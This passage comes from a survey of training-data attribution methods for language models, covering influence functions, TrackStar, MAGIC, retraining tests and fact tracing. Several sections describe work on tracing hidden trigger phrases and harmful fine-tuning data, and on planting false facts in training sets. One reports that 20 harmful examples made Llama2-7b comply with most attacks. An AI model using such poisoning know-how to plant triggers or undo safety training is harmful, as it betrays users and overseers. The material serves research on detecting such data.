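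The multi-stage method was tested on BLOOMZ-560m, a fine-tuned model with 560 million parameters, by using it to find sentences that state the facts in the model's answers. With light damping, it found these sentences better than BM25, gradient dot products and the ordinary influence function. With heavy damping, the gradient-based methods gave similar results because they all approach a dot product. Even the best results were far from perfect, and the test measured factual support rather than the effect of retraining.

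In one case study, the model dolly-v2-3b wrongly answered that fortune cookies originated in China. The highest-scoring Wikipedia article said that the cookies are not a tradition in China and that a similar cookie existed in Kyoto in the 19th century. A text-similarity search had already narrowed the candidates to documents on related subjects, so the article's relevance is only weak evidence that the score identified a cause of the mistake.

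### Which methods need checkpoints

| Method | What it needs from training |
|---|---|
| Ordinary influence functions | The final model |
| TracIn | Several checkpoints and their learning rates |
| LESS | Checkpoints and Adam's averages, from a short warm-up run |
| SOURCE | A few checkpoints, the learning rates and the number of steps |
| MAGIC | A run that can be repeated exactly, with its data in order |
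| Multi-stage influence | The pretrained and fine-tuned models |

Developers of open-weight models often publish only the final parameters. Quirke and colleagues give Llama and Qwen as examples, and conclude that researchers can use SOURCE and MAGIC on such models only for fine-tuning they do themselves. TracIn has the same limit. LESS avoids it by creating its own checkpoints, but these cover the warm-up run, not the original pretraining. Multi-stage influence needs no intermediate checkpoints, but it does need the pretraining documents.

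Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* that when only the final model is available, attribution can measure how sensitive the model is to a document now, but not how much the document contributed during training. Their standard for sensitivity is the difference between further training with and without the document, as in Bae and colleagues' 2022 test, but averaged over random data orders.

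Wei and colleagues compared this standard with gradient-based scores on tabular, image and text data. Simple gradient comparisons sometimes matched it well after a little further training, but they matched it less well after more training. Influence functions were more consistent but never matched it as closely as the simple comparisons did at their best.

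## How well do the scores predict retraining?

Quirke and colleagues compared four attribution methods on one model. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and retrained it 400 times on different subsets of the data. They then computed the linear datamodeling score (LDS) for 50 test passages. The LDS is the rank correlation between predicted and actual results.

| Method | LDS | Ordinary correlation | Pairs of models in the right order |
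|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | 0.983 | 0.979 | 94% |
| SOURCE | 0.387 | 0.431 | 63% |
| EK-FAC | 0.257 | 0.295 | 59% |
| TrackStar | 0.184 | 0.206 | 56% |

The last column converts the LDS into how often the predictions would correctly identify which of two retrained models has the lower loss on a passage, assuming that predictions and losses roughly follow a bell curve. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

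The methods that use more of the training run did better. MAGIC differentiates through every step and SOURCE uses several checkpoints, while EK-FAC and TrackStar use only one. Some of the gap between EK-FAC and TrackStar is probably due to compression, since TrackStar compressed each module's gradient to 1,024 numbers and EK-FAC used no compression.

The test also favors MAGIC because Quirke and colleagues followed Ilyas and Engstrom's set-up, which measures effects on a single training run. Averaging over many retraining seeds might narrow the gap.

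### What a correlation of 0.2 permits

TrackStar's predictions have a Pearson correlation of about 0.2 with the losses of retrained models, so they explain only about 4% of the variation in loss between those models. That is too little to predict a single model's loss, but the predictions can still be useful for choosing groups of documents.

Suppose a corpus has 10,000 documents, and the scores have a correlation of 0.2 with the documents' true effects. If effects add up and retraining has no noise, the LDS is about 0.2. If we assume bell curves again and measure each effect in standard deviations from the average, the 100 highest-scoring documents have an average effect of 0.53, or 53 in total. The total for 100 documents chosen at random typically differs from zero by about 10. Removing the high-scoring group therefore changes the output about five times as much as a typical random removal,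 with both changes measured relative to removing 100 average documents.

The same scores are a poor guide to the effect of any one document. Even the highest-scoring document in this example has about a one in five chance of having a below-average effect. A correlation of 0.2 can justify filtering a dataset by score, but it is too weak to support a claim that a particular web page caused an answer.

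### MAGIC becomes less accurate as more data is removed

Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC on an image classifier, GPT-2 and Gemma-2B. They fine-tuned Gemma-2B on three sets of instructions, using small add-on matrices (LoRA), and predicted its loss on exam questions. When they removed a random 1% of the training data, MAGIC's LDS was 0.97, while TRAK and EK-FAC did no better than chance. On the image classifier, MAGIC's LDS was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for the best existing method.

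MAGIC also predicted the size of the loss, which the LDS does not measure. The predictions from TRAK and EK-FAC had the wrong order of magnitude, so Ilyas and Engstrom had to rescale them to plot them on the same graph.

MAGIC's LDS fell as the share of data removed increased, up to 20%, because its straight-line prediction becomes less accurate further from the full dataset. In the earlier example of the mean, such a prediction falls short of the true change by 1% when 1% of the numbers are removed and by 20% when 20% are removed. In a neural network, the shortfall can differ between subsets of the same size, so the predictions can also rank those subsets in the wrong order.

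Papers differ widely in how much data they remove. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) uses 100 published retraining results for GPT-2 on WikiText, each from a model trained on only half of the data. EK-FAC's LDS on GPT-2 was 0.394 in the LoRIF experiments but 0.257 in Quirke and colleagues' test. That difference is about as large as the gap between EK-FAC and SOURCE in the table above.

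### Why there is no LDS for full pretraining

All of these language model results come from fine-tuning. Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) point out in *DATE-LM*, a benchmark for attribution methods, that the LDS needs hundreds of retrained models, which is infeasible for large models. If one pretraining run took a month, 400 runs in sequence would take about 33 years.

Random subsets are also a weak test for rare facts. If ten documents in a huge corpus support a fact, removing a random 1% of the corpus leaves all ten in place about 90% of the time. The LDS then depends mostly on thousands of documents with tiny effects, and measuring those effects would take even more retraining.

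Researchers can retrain small models from scratch with chosen groups of data removed. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) did this with 270 models of 67 million parameters each to check its method for studying grammar. It warns that this check doesn't show that influence scores predict how large the effect of retraining will be. Sindlinger and colleagues trained a model without the sentences containing a given construction, and compared it with the full model to find queries that only the full model got right. They note that their criterion is loose. A model passes if it ranks the correct sentence higher by any margin, so filtering can shrink a large margin without changing the result.

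For models too large to retrain, Quirke and colleagues' library tests whether a method retrieves documents that entail an invented fact. The tail-patch score is another substitute for retraining. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) checked its tail-patch results by retraining from scratch without the 20, 50 or 100 top-ranked examples. The paper presents this as validation, but the check covered only four test samples.

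MAGIC doesn't avoid the problem either, as Lee and colleagues' long pretraining run showed. Quirke and colleagues again used fine-tuning for a larger model, training 7 billion parameters on 130 million tokens, mostly from hazardous biology texts. They scored each token by its effect on a biosecurity test. Removing the 10% of tokens that MAGIC scored highest raised the test loss by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for a random 10%.

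### Li and colleagues' negative result

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) asked *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* and concluded that they mostly don't. They fine-tuned Llama2-7b and Mistral-7b on small datasets, again with LoRA, and set three tasks:

- Given a harmful reply, find the harmful examples in a mixed training set.
- Given a test example, find training examples of the same class, such as the same emotion or the same type of arithmetic problem.
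- Given a reply set off by a hidden trigger phrase, find the training examples that contain that phrase.

They tested LiSSA, DataInf and the plain gradient dot product against RepSim, which compares the model's internal representations of two texts and uses no gradients. The table shows how often each method ranked a correct example first for Llama2-7b.

| Task | Dot product | LiSSA | DataInf | RepSim |
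|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful data, 20 of 40 examples | 95.0% | 95.0% | 92.5% | 97.5% |
| Harmful data, 20 of 250 examples | 0.1% | 0.3% | 7.3% | 97.7% |
| Five emotions | 26.7% | 27.2% | 33.2% | 88.5% |
| Ten sentence transformations | 14.0% | 15.0% | 39.0% | 100% |
| Ten types of arithmetic | 98.0% | 98.0% | 99.0% | 100% |
| Five trigger phrases | 42.6% | 42.6% | 26.0% | 100% |

New models fine-tuned on the examples RepSim selected did better on the emotion and sentence tasks than those fine-tuned on the other methods' selections. On arithmetic, all methods did about equally well.

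Li and colleagues propose three causes. The first is error in the inverse Hessian. They argue that when the Hessian $H$ has low rank, with curvature in only a few directions, $(H+\lambda I)^{-1}$ is close to $I/\lambda$, so the curvature correction does almost nothing. This would explain why LiSSA and the dot product gave such similar results. But the argument works only if the damping is large compared with the curvature, which low rank doesn't guarantee. For example, with damping of 0.1 and a curvature of 10 in a single direction, the correct inverse in that direction is about 0.1, while $I/\lambda$ gives 10.

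The second cause is uncertain convergence. The gradient methods' accuracy fluctuated during fine-tuning, while RepSim's stayed high. This fits the earlier evidence that scores depend on the checkpoint.

They consider the third cause the most fundamental: changes in parameters may not reflect changes in behaviour. Fine-tuning on harmful data and on harmless data moved the parameters by the same distance, 0.13, but only the harmful data made the model comply with harmful requests. This result doesn't count against influence functions, because two movements of equal length can have opposite effects on a query, and the score uses the direction of the movement as well as its size.

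The results show that these methods can fail badly. Fine-tuning on just 20 harmful examples raised the rate of successful attacks on Llama2-7b from 0.24% to 91%, so the harmful examples clearly mattered as a group. With 20 harmful examples among 250, random guessing would be right 8% of the time, and all three gradient methods did worse. Noise alone is unlikely to explain this, but a few harmless examples with large gradients could, since none of the three methods normalises gradients.

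But the study doesn't support a conclusion about all language models. It covers two models, small datasets and LoRA fine-tuning, and tests neither EK-FAC nor the LDS. Li and colleagues acknowledge the narrow range of models and tasks. Sun and colleagues ran a similar same-class test on a 500-million-parameter model, using LoGra with a curvature correction and unit normalisation. In 85% of cases, the top-ranked example came from the correct one of 66 language tasks.

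### Retrieval and retraining in DATE-LM

Jiao and colleagues tested attribution methods on three practical tasks: choosing training data, finding toxic examples and tracing facts. No method did best on all three, and simple baselines often matched the gradient methods.

In one test, a 1-billion-parameter model was trained for 200 more steps on selected web text. Average accuracy was 49.8% with random data, 50.3% with either BM25 or gradient cosine similarity, and 50.6% with a classifier that looks for educational text. Gradient selection took 11 times as much computation as BM25. When LESS was used to choose fine-tuning data for Llama 3 8B, it did slightly worse than the average of three random selections on all three target tasks, although Xia and colleagues had reported gains with the same method.

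To test how well the methods trace facts, Jiao and colleagues planted errors in the training data, for example by replacing "Microsoft" with "Google". After fine-tuning, they collected the questions to which the model consistently gave the planted answer. They checked whether each method found the altered examples, then removed the ten examples it ranked highest for each altered name and retrained the model. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1-8B.

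| Method | Altered examples found in the top 50 | Planted answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 31.3% | 27.3% |
| RepSim | 62.5% | 20.2% |
| Gradient dot product | 22.6% | 32.5% |
| Gradient cosine similarity | 62.6% | 1.0% |
| LESS | 49.1% | 23.0% |

RepSim and gradient cosine similarity found almost the same share of the altered examples, but removing the examples chosen by cosine similarity nearly eliminated the planted answers. On the smaller Pythia-1B, the two methods performed almost equally after retraining, at 13.3% and 12.7%.

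The rate before removal was 100% because the questions were chosen to make it so. Some of the drop after removal would probably happen in any retrained model, and the table doesn't include a random removal for comparison. The differences between methods are therefore more informative than the size of the drop.

The gradient-based method, LESS, also did better than RepSim under retraining in the toxicity test. At separating fewer than 100 unsafe examples from 10,000 ordinary conversations, RepSim scored 0.989 on a measure where 1 is perfect, while LESS scored 0.627. Jiao and colleagues then removed each method's top 30 examples and retrained Llama 3.1-8B. The model trained without the LESS selections was less harmful on all three test sets than the one trained without RepSim's.

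This reversal may be partly noise. On one test set, removing the 30 examples RepSim selected raised the rate of harmful replies from 60% to 74%, even though RepSim had identified the unsafe examples almost perfectly. Jiao and colleagues averaged over five rounds of replies from each model, but this doesn't remove the variation between training runs.

### Where text similarity matches gradients

Text similarity works well for finding a broad category of text, but it usually predicts retraining poorly. In Sun and colleagues' tests, LoGra's average LDS was 0.185, compared with 0.100 for TF-IDF, a simpler method related to BM25, and 0.077 for GTE-Small, a general text encoder. Similarity between the model's own final-layer representations averaged only 0.039.

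The exception was SafeRLHF, a set of safe and unsafe replies, on which GTE-Small and LoGra both had an LDS of 0.268. An encoder that recognises unsafe text can predict much of the result of retraining if two training subsets differ mainly in how many unsafe replies they contain. On FLAN, a mixture of 66 language tasks, GTE-Small's LDS was only 0.009.

*Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior* (Anders, Da Silva Gameiro et al., 2026) compares the documents that BM25 and EK-FAC rank highest when each ranks 100,000 training documents for each of 100 queries. On OLMo2-1B, the two top-100 lists shared 11% of their documents, about 100 times the overlap expected from unrelated rankings. Gradient scores computed without the Hessian had a 1% overlap with BM25. Overlap on individual queries ranged from none to almost complete.

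They suggest using BM25 to select candidates and ranking them by influence. But only 28% of EK-FAC's top 100 documents were in BM25's top 1,000, so a filter that kept 1,000 documents would lose most of the ones EK-FAC ranks highest. They also ignore the sign of the score when ranking by influence, so the ranking mixes documents that make the reply more likely with ones that make it less likely.

### Agreement between attribution methods

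In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared 12 methods from four families: gradients, the model's internal states, external text encoders and word overlap. They fine-tuned seven models on five tasks and scored 1,000 documents for each combination. Rankings from different families had little in common, and the rank correlation between gradient and text encoder methods was negligible. This pattern held across models of different sizes and makers.

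Schoenegger and Roth also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method ranks higher. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only when both methods came from the same family. Gradient methods with and without a Hessian correction predicted each other's choices well, even though their rank correlation was close to zero on average. Schoenegger and Roth conclude that methods can agree on the relative importance of documents without agreeing on the full ranking.

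Another explanation is that their test fits a separate weight for each query, and the weight can be negative, so it counts an exactly reversed ranking as perfectly predictable. Kendall's $\tau$ is the share of document pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. With only one weight to fit, 75% accuracy requires a $\tau$ of roughly 0.5 or −0.5. If accuracy is high but the average $\tau$ is near zero, the two methods probably agree on some queries and give nearly opposite rankings on others, which would make one a poor substitute for the other.

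Agreement doesn't show that either ranking is right. Gradient methods start from the same gradients, so they can share the same errors.

### How the choice of test changes the ranking

The ranking of two methods can reverse when the test changes, as in these results from Sun and colleagues and Jiao and colleagues. FTRACE is a fact-tracing benchmark based on work by Akyürek and colleagues, and the two FTRACE rows are for Llama 3.1-8B.

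| Test | Text similarity | Gradient method | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| LDS on FLAN | GTE-Small: 0.009 | LoGra: 0.198 | Gradients |
| Same safety label on SafeRLHF | GTE-Small: 90.6% | LoGra: 83.2% | Similarity |
| Supporting examples in the top 50 on FTRACE | BM25: 86.6% | LESS: 3.6% | Similarity |
| Facts still correct after removing the top ten examples on FTRACE (lower is better) | BM25: 39.3% | LESS: 29.3% | Gradients |

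On FTRACE, LESS found almost none of the labelled examples, yet removing the examples it chose damaged the model's answers more. Jiao and colleagues saw the same reversal in both of the smaller models they tested. This resembles Park and colleagues' earlier finding that the model didn't depend most on the abstracts that stated a fact.

Retrieval benchmarks also give conflicting results. RepSim was nearly perfect at finding the right class in Li and colleagues' tests but weak in all of Yu and colleagues' tests, where the queries were phrased unlike any training document. Yu and colleagues argue that existing benchmarks differ in too many ways at once to show why a method fails. They also found that a small change to the method, replacing the usual loss with the negative log-odds of each token, improved retraining results on FTRACE for TRAK, EK-FAC and the gradient dot product by a factor of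 up to 4.9.

*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) proposes judging attribution by whether it helps people make decisions about pretraining, and identifies explanation as attribution's distinctive contribution. For choosing which web pages to train on, BM25 did as well as gradient cosine similarity in DATE-LM with far less computation. But retraining tests mostly favour gradients for predicting what a model would lose without certain documents.

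## Do high-scoring documents contain the fact or grammatical rule in question?

Often they don't. In the largest test so far, TrackStar ranked a passage stating the fact in its top ten for only about half of the facts, compared with 85% for BM25. The gradient methods may be missing the documents that taught the model the fact, or the model may have learned it partly from documents that never state it. Retrieval tests alone can't distinguish between these explanations, because a document counts as correct only if it states the fact.

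### The first fact-tracing tests

Akyürek and colleagues built the first benchmark for fact tracing in 2022. They started from T-REx, a collection of Wikipedia sentences labeled with the facts they state. They blanked out one entity in each sentence and fine-tuned mT5, a multilingual language model, to fill in the blanks. The test covered facts that the model got wrong before fine-tuning and correct after it, so the model should have learned them from the fine-tuning sentences.

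BM25 had a mean reciprocal rank (MRR) of 0.78, compared with 0.64 for a comparison of the model's internal representations and 0.49 for TracIn, even with unit normalisation and a correction for the optimiser. To save computation, the latter two methods ranked only the sentences that state the fact and about 300 others: BM25's top 100, 100 with the same answer as the query, and 100 random ones. This should have helped them, because searching the full collection could only have lowered their scores, while BM25's was already exact.

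Two features of the test put the gradient method at a disadvantage. mT5 had already been trained on Wikipedia, so the gradients during fine-tuning may have been too small to be informative. Consistent with this, TracIn's MRR rose to 0.62 when it used checkpoints from pretraining instead of fine-tuning. The queries also shared many words with the sentences, which favors BM25 because it ranks by word overlap.

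To remove both problems, Akyürek and colleagues wrote facts about 5,000 made-up entities. The same entity could be "entity-4" in one place and "IV-entity" in another, and the wording of the relations between entities also varied. On these facts TracIn had a perfect MRR of 1.00, against 0.88 for BM25, though TracIn again ranked only a small set of candidates. BM25 also fell behind when Jiao and colleagues planted wrong names in the training data. They attribute this to the loss of word overlap. BM25's lead therefore depends heavily on how much wording the queries and documents share.

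### Searching a whole pretraining corpus

Chang and colleagues searched whole corpora instead of a few hundred candidates. They ran one search over all of C4, the web corpus on which they had pretrained their 8-billion-parameter model, and another over the 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences from T-REx. They compared TrackStar with BM25 and with Gecko, a text encoder from Google.

| Collection searched | Method | MRR | Facts with a supporting document in the top ten | Tail-patch score |
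|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | BM25 | 0.687 | 84.5% | +0.83% |
| C4 | Gecko | 0.636 | 82.6% | +0.54% |
| C4 | TrackStar | 0.338 | 51.5% | +2.11% |
| Wikipedia | BM25 | 0.592 | 77.3% | +0.41% |
| Wikipedia | Gecko | 0.620 | 79.4% | +0.31% |
| Wikipedia | TrackStar | 0.365 | 49.6% | +0.90% |
| Wikipedia | Sentences labelled as stating the fact | – | – | +0.52% |

On C4, TrackStar's MRR was half of BM25's, but one training step on a passage that TrackStar chose raised the probability of the right answer 2.5 times as much as a step on one that BM25 chose. Even sentences known to state the fact (last row) raised it less than TrackStar's choices did. The top-ranked document alone gave 1.90% for TrackStar and 0.89% for the labelled sentences, so averaging over ten documents doesn't explain the difference. The order also stayed the same when the researchers rephrased the queries in two other ways.

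The C4 passages had no labels, so another language model judged whether each one supported the fact. In a manual check, it was wrong about 13% of the passages it had marked as supporting and 11% of the others. Overlooking supporting passages could hide some of TrackStar's successes, since a result counts as a miss if the only supporting passage among the ten is overlooked.

TRAK's MRR fell from 0.401 with about 300 wrong candidates to 0.001 with 19.6 million, partly because the collection was so much larger. An MRR of 0.4 corresponds to a rank between second and third, so perhaps one or two of the 300 wrong candidates, or about 0.5%, scored higher than the right sentence. If 0.5% of 19.6 million sentences scored higher, the right sentence would rank about 98,000th.

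The collection's size can't be the whole explanation, because TrackStar searched the same 19.6 million sentences. TRAK's per-document correction and its lack of unit normalisation can both give an irrelevant sentence an extremely high score. A collection of millions is likely to contain many such sentences, though a sample of 300 may contain none. A good result on a small candidate set is therefore weak evidence that a method can search a large corpus.

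TrackStar's MRR rose with model size and amount of training. Chang and colleagues take this as a sign that more capable models rely more on documents that state a fact. It could also mean that larger models' gradients are better at matching meaning, even if the models' use of the documents hasn't changed.

### Does the tail-patch test favour gradient methods?

To some extent it does. Suppose an optimiser takes one small step of size $\eta$ on document $z$, dividing each gradient entry by $\sqrt V$ as Adafactor, the optimiser used here, roughly does. The change in the log-probability of the target $q$ is then approximately

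$$\eta\,\nabla L(q,\theta)^\top\,\frac{\nabla L(z,\theta)}{\sqrt V}.$$

A gradient method already computes something close to this at the same checkpoint. A method that picks documents by how well their gradients align with the query's should therefore do well on the test almost by design, while BM25 lacks this advantage.

Despite this advantage, choosing documents by plain gradient dot products gave lower tail-patch scores than BM25 on both collections. One likely reason is that Adafactor normally limits the size of each update, so a document with a very large gradient gets a high score without causing an equally large step. The test can therefore identify a bad gradient method, but it doesn't fairly compare a good one with BM25.

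Saturation is a bigger problem, and it affects some methods' choices more than others. The comparison looks different once we separate facts that the model already answers correctly from those it gets wrong:

| Tail-patch score on Wikipedia sentences | Model already right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences labelled as stating the fact | +0.32% | +1.10% |
| BM25 | +0.30% | +0.66% |
| TrackStar | +0.69% | +1.42% |

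TrackStar's choices had more than twice the effect of the labelled sentences when the model already knew the fact, but only about 30% more effect when it didn't. The labelled sentences may therefore seem weak largely because they were tested after the model had learned the facts in them. The model was trained on C4, not on this Wikipedia collection, so the test can't measure what it learned from these sentences.

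Removing documents and retraining avoids both problems. Yu and colleagues did this with a small version of mT5 and the 1.56 million fine-tuning examples from the first benchmark. They chose 50 facts that the model had learned in fine-tuning. Because 11,522 examples stated at least one of these facts, they removed the same number for each attribution method, using the examples that the method selected. They then retrained the model and measured how far its accuracy fell below that of models retrained with nothing removed.

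| Examples removed | Share of the examples stating each fact | Fall in accuracy on the 50 facts | Fall on other facts of the same type |
|---|---|---|---|
| All that state the facts | 100% | 9 points | 1 point |
| BM25's choices | 76% | 15 points | 2 points |
| TRAK's choices | 13% | 8 points | 4 points |
| EK-FAC's choices | 17% | 30 points | 11 points |
| EK-FAC's choices, with log-odds gradients and only the top ten tokens | 28% | 46 points | 14 points |

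Removing every example that stated the facts had surprisingly little effect, as Park and colleagues had found earlier with the same kind of data. Removing the examples EK-FAC selected did far more damage, even though they included only a small share of those that stated the facts. This confirms at least one conclusion from the tail-patch test, that documents that don't state a fact can matter more than those that do.

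The last column shows that removing the examples EK-FAC chose also lowered accuracy on other facts of the same type, such as other people's birthplaces. Yu and colleagues conclude that some of these examples teach the model what kind of answer a question needs. But accuracy on the 50 chosen facts fell about three times as much, and accuracy on other types of facts hardly changed, so the removal didn't simply damage the whole model.

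Because of mT5's earlier training on Wikipedia, though, this experiment can't show where the model first met the facts.

### What the other documents contain

Many of the passages TrackStar found in C4 are plausibly connected to the answer. For facts that occur between 100 and 1,000 times in the corpus, Chang and colleagues found that close to 40% of the top ten passages stated the fact. Another 40% at least partly matched the name of one of the two entities. Across all facts, 62% of the passages contained at least part of the answer, and training on these passages might simply make the model more likely to produce that word.

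Some high-scoring passages could help a model guess the answer from a person's name. The model correctly answered that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, and the top passage was about a different Alemayehu, a professor who writes on Ethiopian affairs. When the model was asked what language Lars Johansson speaks, the top passage was a family record of a Lars Johan Larsson born in 1849. Other passages show the same relation between different entities. For "Disneyland is named after", the top passage stated that Gerlaw City is named after Robert Gerlaw.

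A few passages were noise. For example, the top result for the city where Cadillac was formed advertised a podcast about games and comics. It is hard to tell a surprising cause from a mistake like this by reading the text alone. The Gerlaw City passage seems reasonable only because we can imagine a connection to the answer, and nobody tested that connection by removing the passage.

Chang and colleagues also searched for passages that supported the model's answers to 1,592 queries where it was marked wrong. For 28.5% of these queries, at least one of the top ten passages stated the model's answer. Many of these answers were actually correct. For example, the model called Ricky Gervais an actor, but the dataset accepted only "comedian". Only 7% of all the passages stated the model's answer, however, and far more matched just part of a name, which is consistent with the model guessing from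 partial information.

### Removing a property and then looking for it

Sindlinger and colleagues first checked which answers depended on a particular set of training sentences, and only then tested whether influence scores could find those sentences. Their method has three steps:

1. Find all the training sentences with some property, such as a grammatical construction, and train one model with them and one without.
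2. Keep only the queries that the first model gets right and the second gets wrong.
3. Score a sample of training sentences for these queries, and count how many of the top ten have the property.

The researchers trained GPT-2-style models with up to 356 million parameters on as many as 5.6 billion tokens. In the grammar tests, a model saw a grammatical and an ungrammatical sentence and had to give the grammatical one a higher probability. The researchers ranked each training sentence by the difference between its scores for the two test sentences.

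To test facts, the researchers had a model choose the right answer from a list, under three phrasings. They removed every sentence that mentioned both entities in the fact, and sentences that mentioned only one unless that entity appeared in at least 30,000 sentences. They used two models for this test, one trained on Common Corpus, a collection of openly licensed text, and one trained on Wikipedia. The grammar results here are for the model trained on 5.6 billion tokens of Common Corpus.

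| Property | Accuracy with the sentences | Accuracy without them | Queries lost | Queries gained | Best precision in the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "There are few cars", not "There are all cars" | 98.1% | 91.3% | 69 | 1 | 86% |
| "I'm not playing anymore", not "I'm playing anymore" | 86.0% | 54.0% | 33 | 1 | 51% |
| "Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?" | 58.7% | 44.5% | 191 | 49 | 50% |
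| "The boy hurt himself", not "The boy hurt herself" | 75.0% | 49.9% | 354 | 103 | 30% |
| Facts, Common Corpus | 18.8% | 15.1% | 52 | 30 | 35% |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 20.5% | 17.3% | 261 | 158 | 26% |

K-FAC had the best precision for all four constructions, and TrackStar had the best precision for facts. Gradient cosine similarity was usually the weakest, with precision between 12% and 77% on the constructions. Random selection would score far below all these figures on facts, since the sentences removed for all the facts together made up about 1% of each corpus.

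The "gained" column, which counts queries that only the model trained without the sentences got right, deserves more attention than the paper gives it. The removed sentences can't have taught that model the answer, so these changes must have another cause. Sindlinger and colleagues suggest that removing sentences about Warsaw, for example, can make "Prague" the model's top answer for the capital of the Czech Republic. The two models also saw their data in different orders. If the order alone can make a model gain a fact, it can also make it lose one, so some of the 261 lost facts may never have depended on the removed sentences. Precision is generally lower where gains are common relative to losses, as we'd expect if the selected queries include many facts lost by chance. Several training runs with different seeds would help separate chance losses from those caused by removing the sentences,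 but the study used one.

BM25 found the reflexive pronouns perfectly, tied with the best gradient method on word order in questions, and did worse on everything else. Its best and worst results are not very informative, because the test subtracts the score for an incorrect sentence from the score for the correct one. Subtracting the score for "The boy hurt herself" leaves BM25 matching on the word "himself", and the researchers had defined the construction by a list of such words. With facts, the difference between "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany" leaves only "France", so BM25 no longer matches on "Paris". It improved substantially when ranking by the correct sentence alone, so its poor result on facts doesn't contradict its lead on C4.

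Most of the top sentences that lacked the grammatical construction were still related to it. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" has no reflexive pronoun, but it links "boy" to the masculine "his". Some apparent errors may also be labelling mistakes. In a check of 100 sentences, the filter for question word order found only 62% of the real cases, and 62% of the sentences it picked had that word order.

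For reflexives and question word order, precision was only slightly higher on queries that depended on the removed sentences than on those the model hadn't learned. This suggests the scores for these constructions partly reflect resemblance to the query.

Of the ten Wikipedia sentences that K-FAC scored highest for each fact, only 19% mentioned both of the fact's entities, while 66% mentioned just one. About 22% had no finite verb (for example, "Buenos Aires, October 23."), and most of these named a relevant entity.

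Unit normalisation explains the preference for such short sentences. Suppose every token's gradient has length one, and one gradient points in the query's direction while the others point in unrelated directions. A sentence with $T$ tokens then has a cosine similarity of $1/\sqrt T$ with the query, which is 0.5 for four tokens and 0.2 for 25. Even if two of the 25 gradients pointed in the query's direction, the similarity would be only 0.38. A bare mention of a city can therefore outrank a full sentence that states the fact.

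But counting every sentence with one entity as a miss may be too strict. The researchers had removed many such sentences from the second model's training data too, and their removal could be why a fact disappeared. On the other hand, for each fact, the methods searched all the supporting sentences but only 5 million others. Precision would probably be lower in a search of the full Wikipedia corpus, which has nearly 40 times as many. The models are also far smaller than current ones, and Grosse and colleagues found more abstract connections in larger models, so the figures for current models could be higher or lower.

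### Missed documents or indirect learning?

Tests with invented facts give the clearest evidence that gradient methods can miss the right documents. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on descriptions of 50 made-up functions. Each function always returned the same made-up token, so the model could not have learned the answer anywhere else. The test questions used a phrasing that never appeared in the descriptions.

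With one description per function, TRAK ranked the correct description first about 90% of the time. With 50 per function, fewer than 10% of its top 50 results were correct. EK-FAC fell from 70% to 45%, and the other gradient methods stayed below 35% in both cases. BM25 was almost perfect because each function had a unique name.

The gradients contained the evidence, but irrelevant tokens obscured it. In one test, the gradient dot product found 1% of the right documents. Using log-odds gradients, which don't shrink when the model predicts a token confidently, raised this to 35%, and also counting only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document raised it to 100%. On a harder task with invented rules for sorting objects, the same two changes raised the average share of right documents that EK-FAC found from 19% to 55%.

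Even when the facts are invented, a document can make the right answer more likely without stating the fact in question. The lexical distractors in this benchmark use the query's exact wording and end in the right answer, but they name a different function. Gradient methods often ranked them highly. A model that has often seen this wording followed by that answer could well become more likely to repeat it. Only retraining without the distractors would show whether the high scores were mistakes.

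The strongest evidence that models learn real facts indirectly comes from removing the sentences that support those facts from the training data. Sindlinger and colleagues trained a model on Wikipedia that got 659 of the tested facts right. A model trained without the supporting sentences still got 398 of those (60%) right. Some supporting sentences probably escaped removal because they used an unexpected name for an entity, and choosing from a list is easier than recalling an answer. But lucky guesses can't explain many of these answers, because the lists had about 32 options on average and the model had to be right under all three phrasings. It probably relied on clues such as the nationality a name suggests or the most common answer to a type of question.

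Both readings are partly right, as the retraining results of Yu and colleagues show. Their changes to EK-FAC raised the share of fact-stating examples it found from 17% to 28%, and the fall in accuracy after retraining grew from 30 to 46 points, so the original method had missed documents that mattered. But the improved version still left out most of the fact-stating examples, and removing all of those examples lowered accuracy by only 9 points.

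A high-scoring document that lacks the fact may be a search error or a real influence on the answer, probably depending on the fact. A model can't infer the value of an invented function from its name, so a search that misses the function's description has failed. But it can infer from Lars Johansson's name that he speaks Swedish, and a passage about another Lars may have helped it do so. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the only evidence that such passages matter comes from the tail-patch test, which can't show what the model would have answered if it had been trained without them.

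## What have influence functions revealed about how models generalise?

Language models often produce text that appears nowhere in their training data. The documents with the most influence on such an output may show what the model generalised from. Most of the evidence comes from people reading the top-ranked documents. Only a few studies have changed the data or the model to test whether those documents matter.

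### Many documents share the influence

Grosse and colleagues ran the first large study, using EK-FAC on four models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. Their queries included simple facts, code, maths problems and replies from an AI assistant. They searched only part of the pretraining corpus.

No single training sequence had a large influence on an ordinary reply. An influence score of 1 means that adding a copy of the sequence to the training data would multiply the probability of the whole output by about 2.7. For eight queries on the 52-billion-parameter model, no sequence scored above 1 and few scored above 0.1. Influence was still uneven. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of sequences supplied between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query.

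Low influence scores alone don't rule out memorisation, because when a text has many copies, each copy can have little influence. Grosse and colleagues ran six queries built from famous passages, and the top sequences always contained the passage. But for the first line of *Anna Karenina*, the top sequence scored only 0.009, even though the top 100 all contained nearly the same words. Reading the sequences gives better evidence against copying. Apart from famous quotations and similar cases, the researchers found no clear example of an assistant reply that repeated a sentence from the training data. They may have missed subtler copying, or sources outside the part of the corpus they searched.

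### Larger models match themes as well as words

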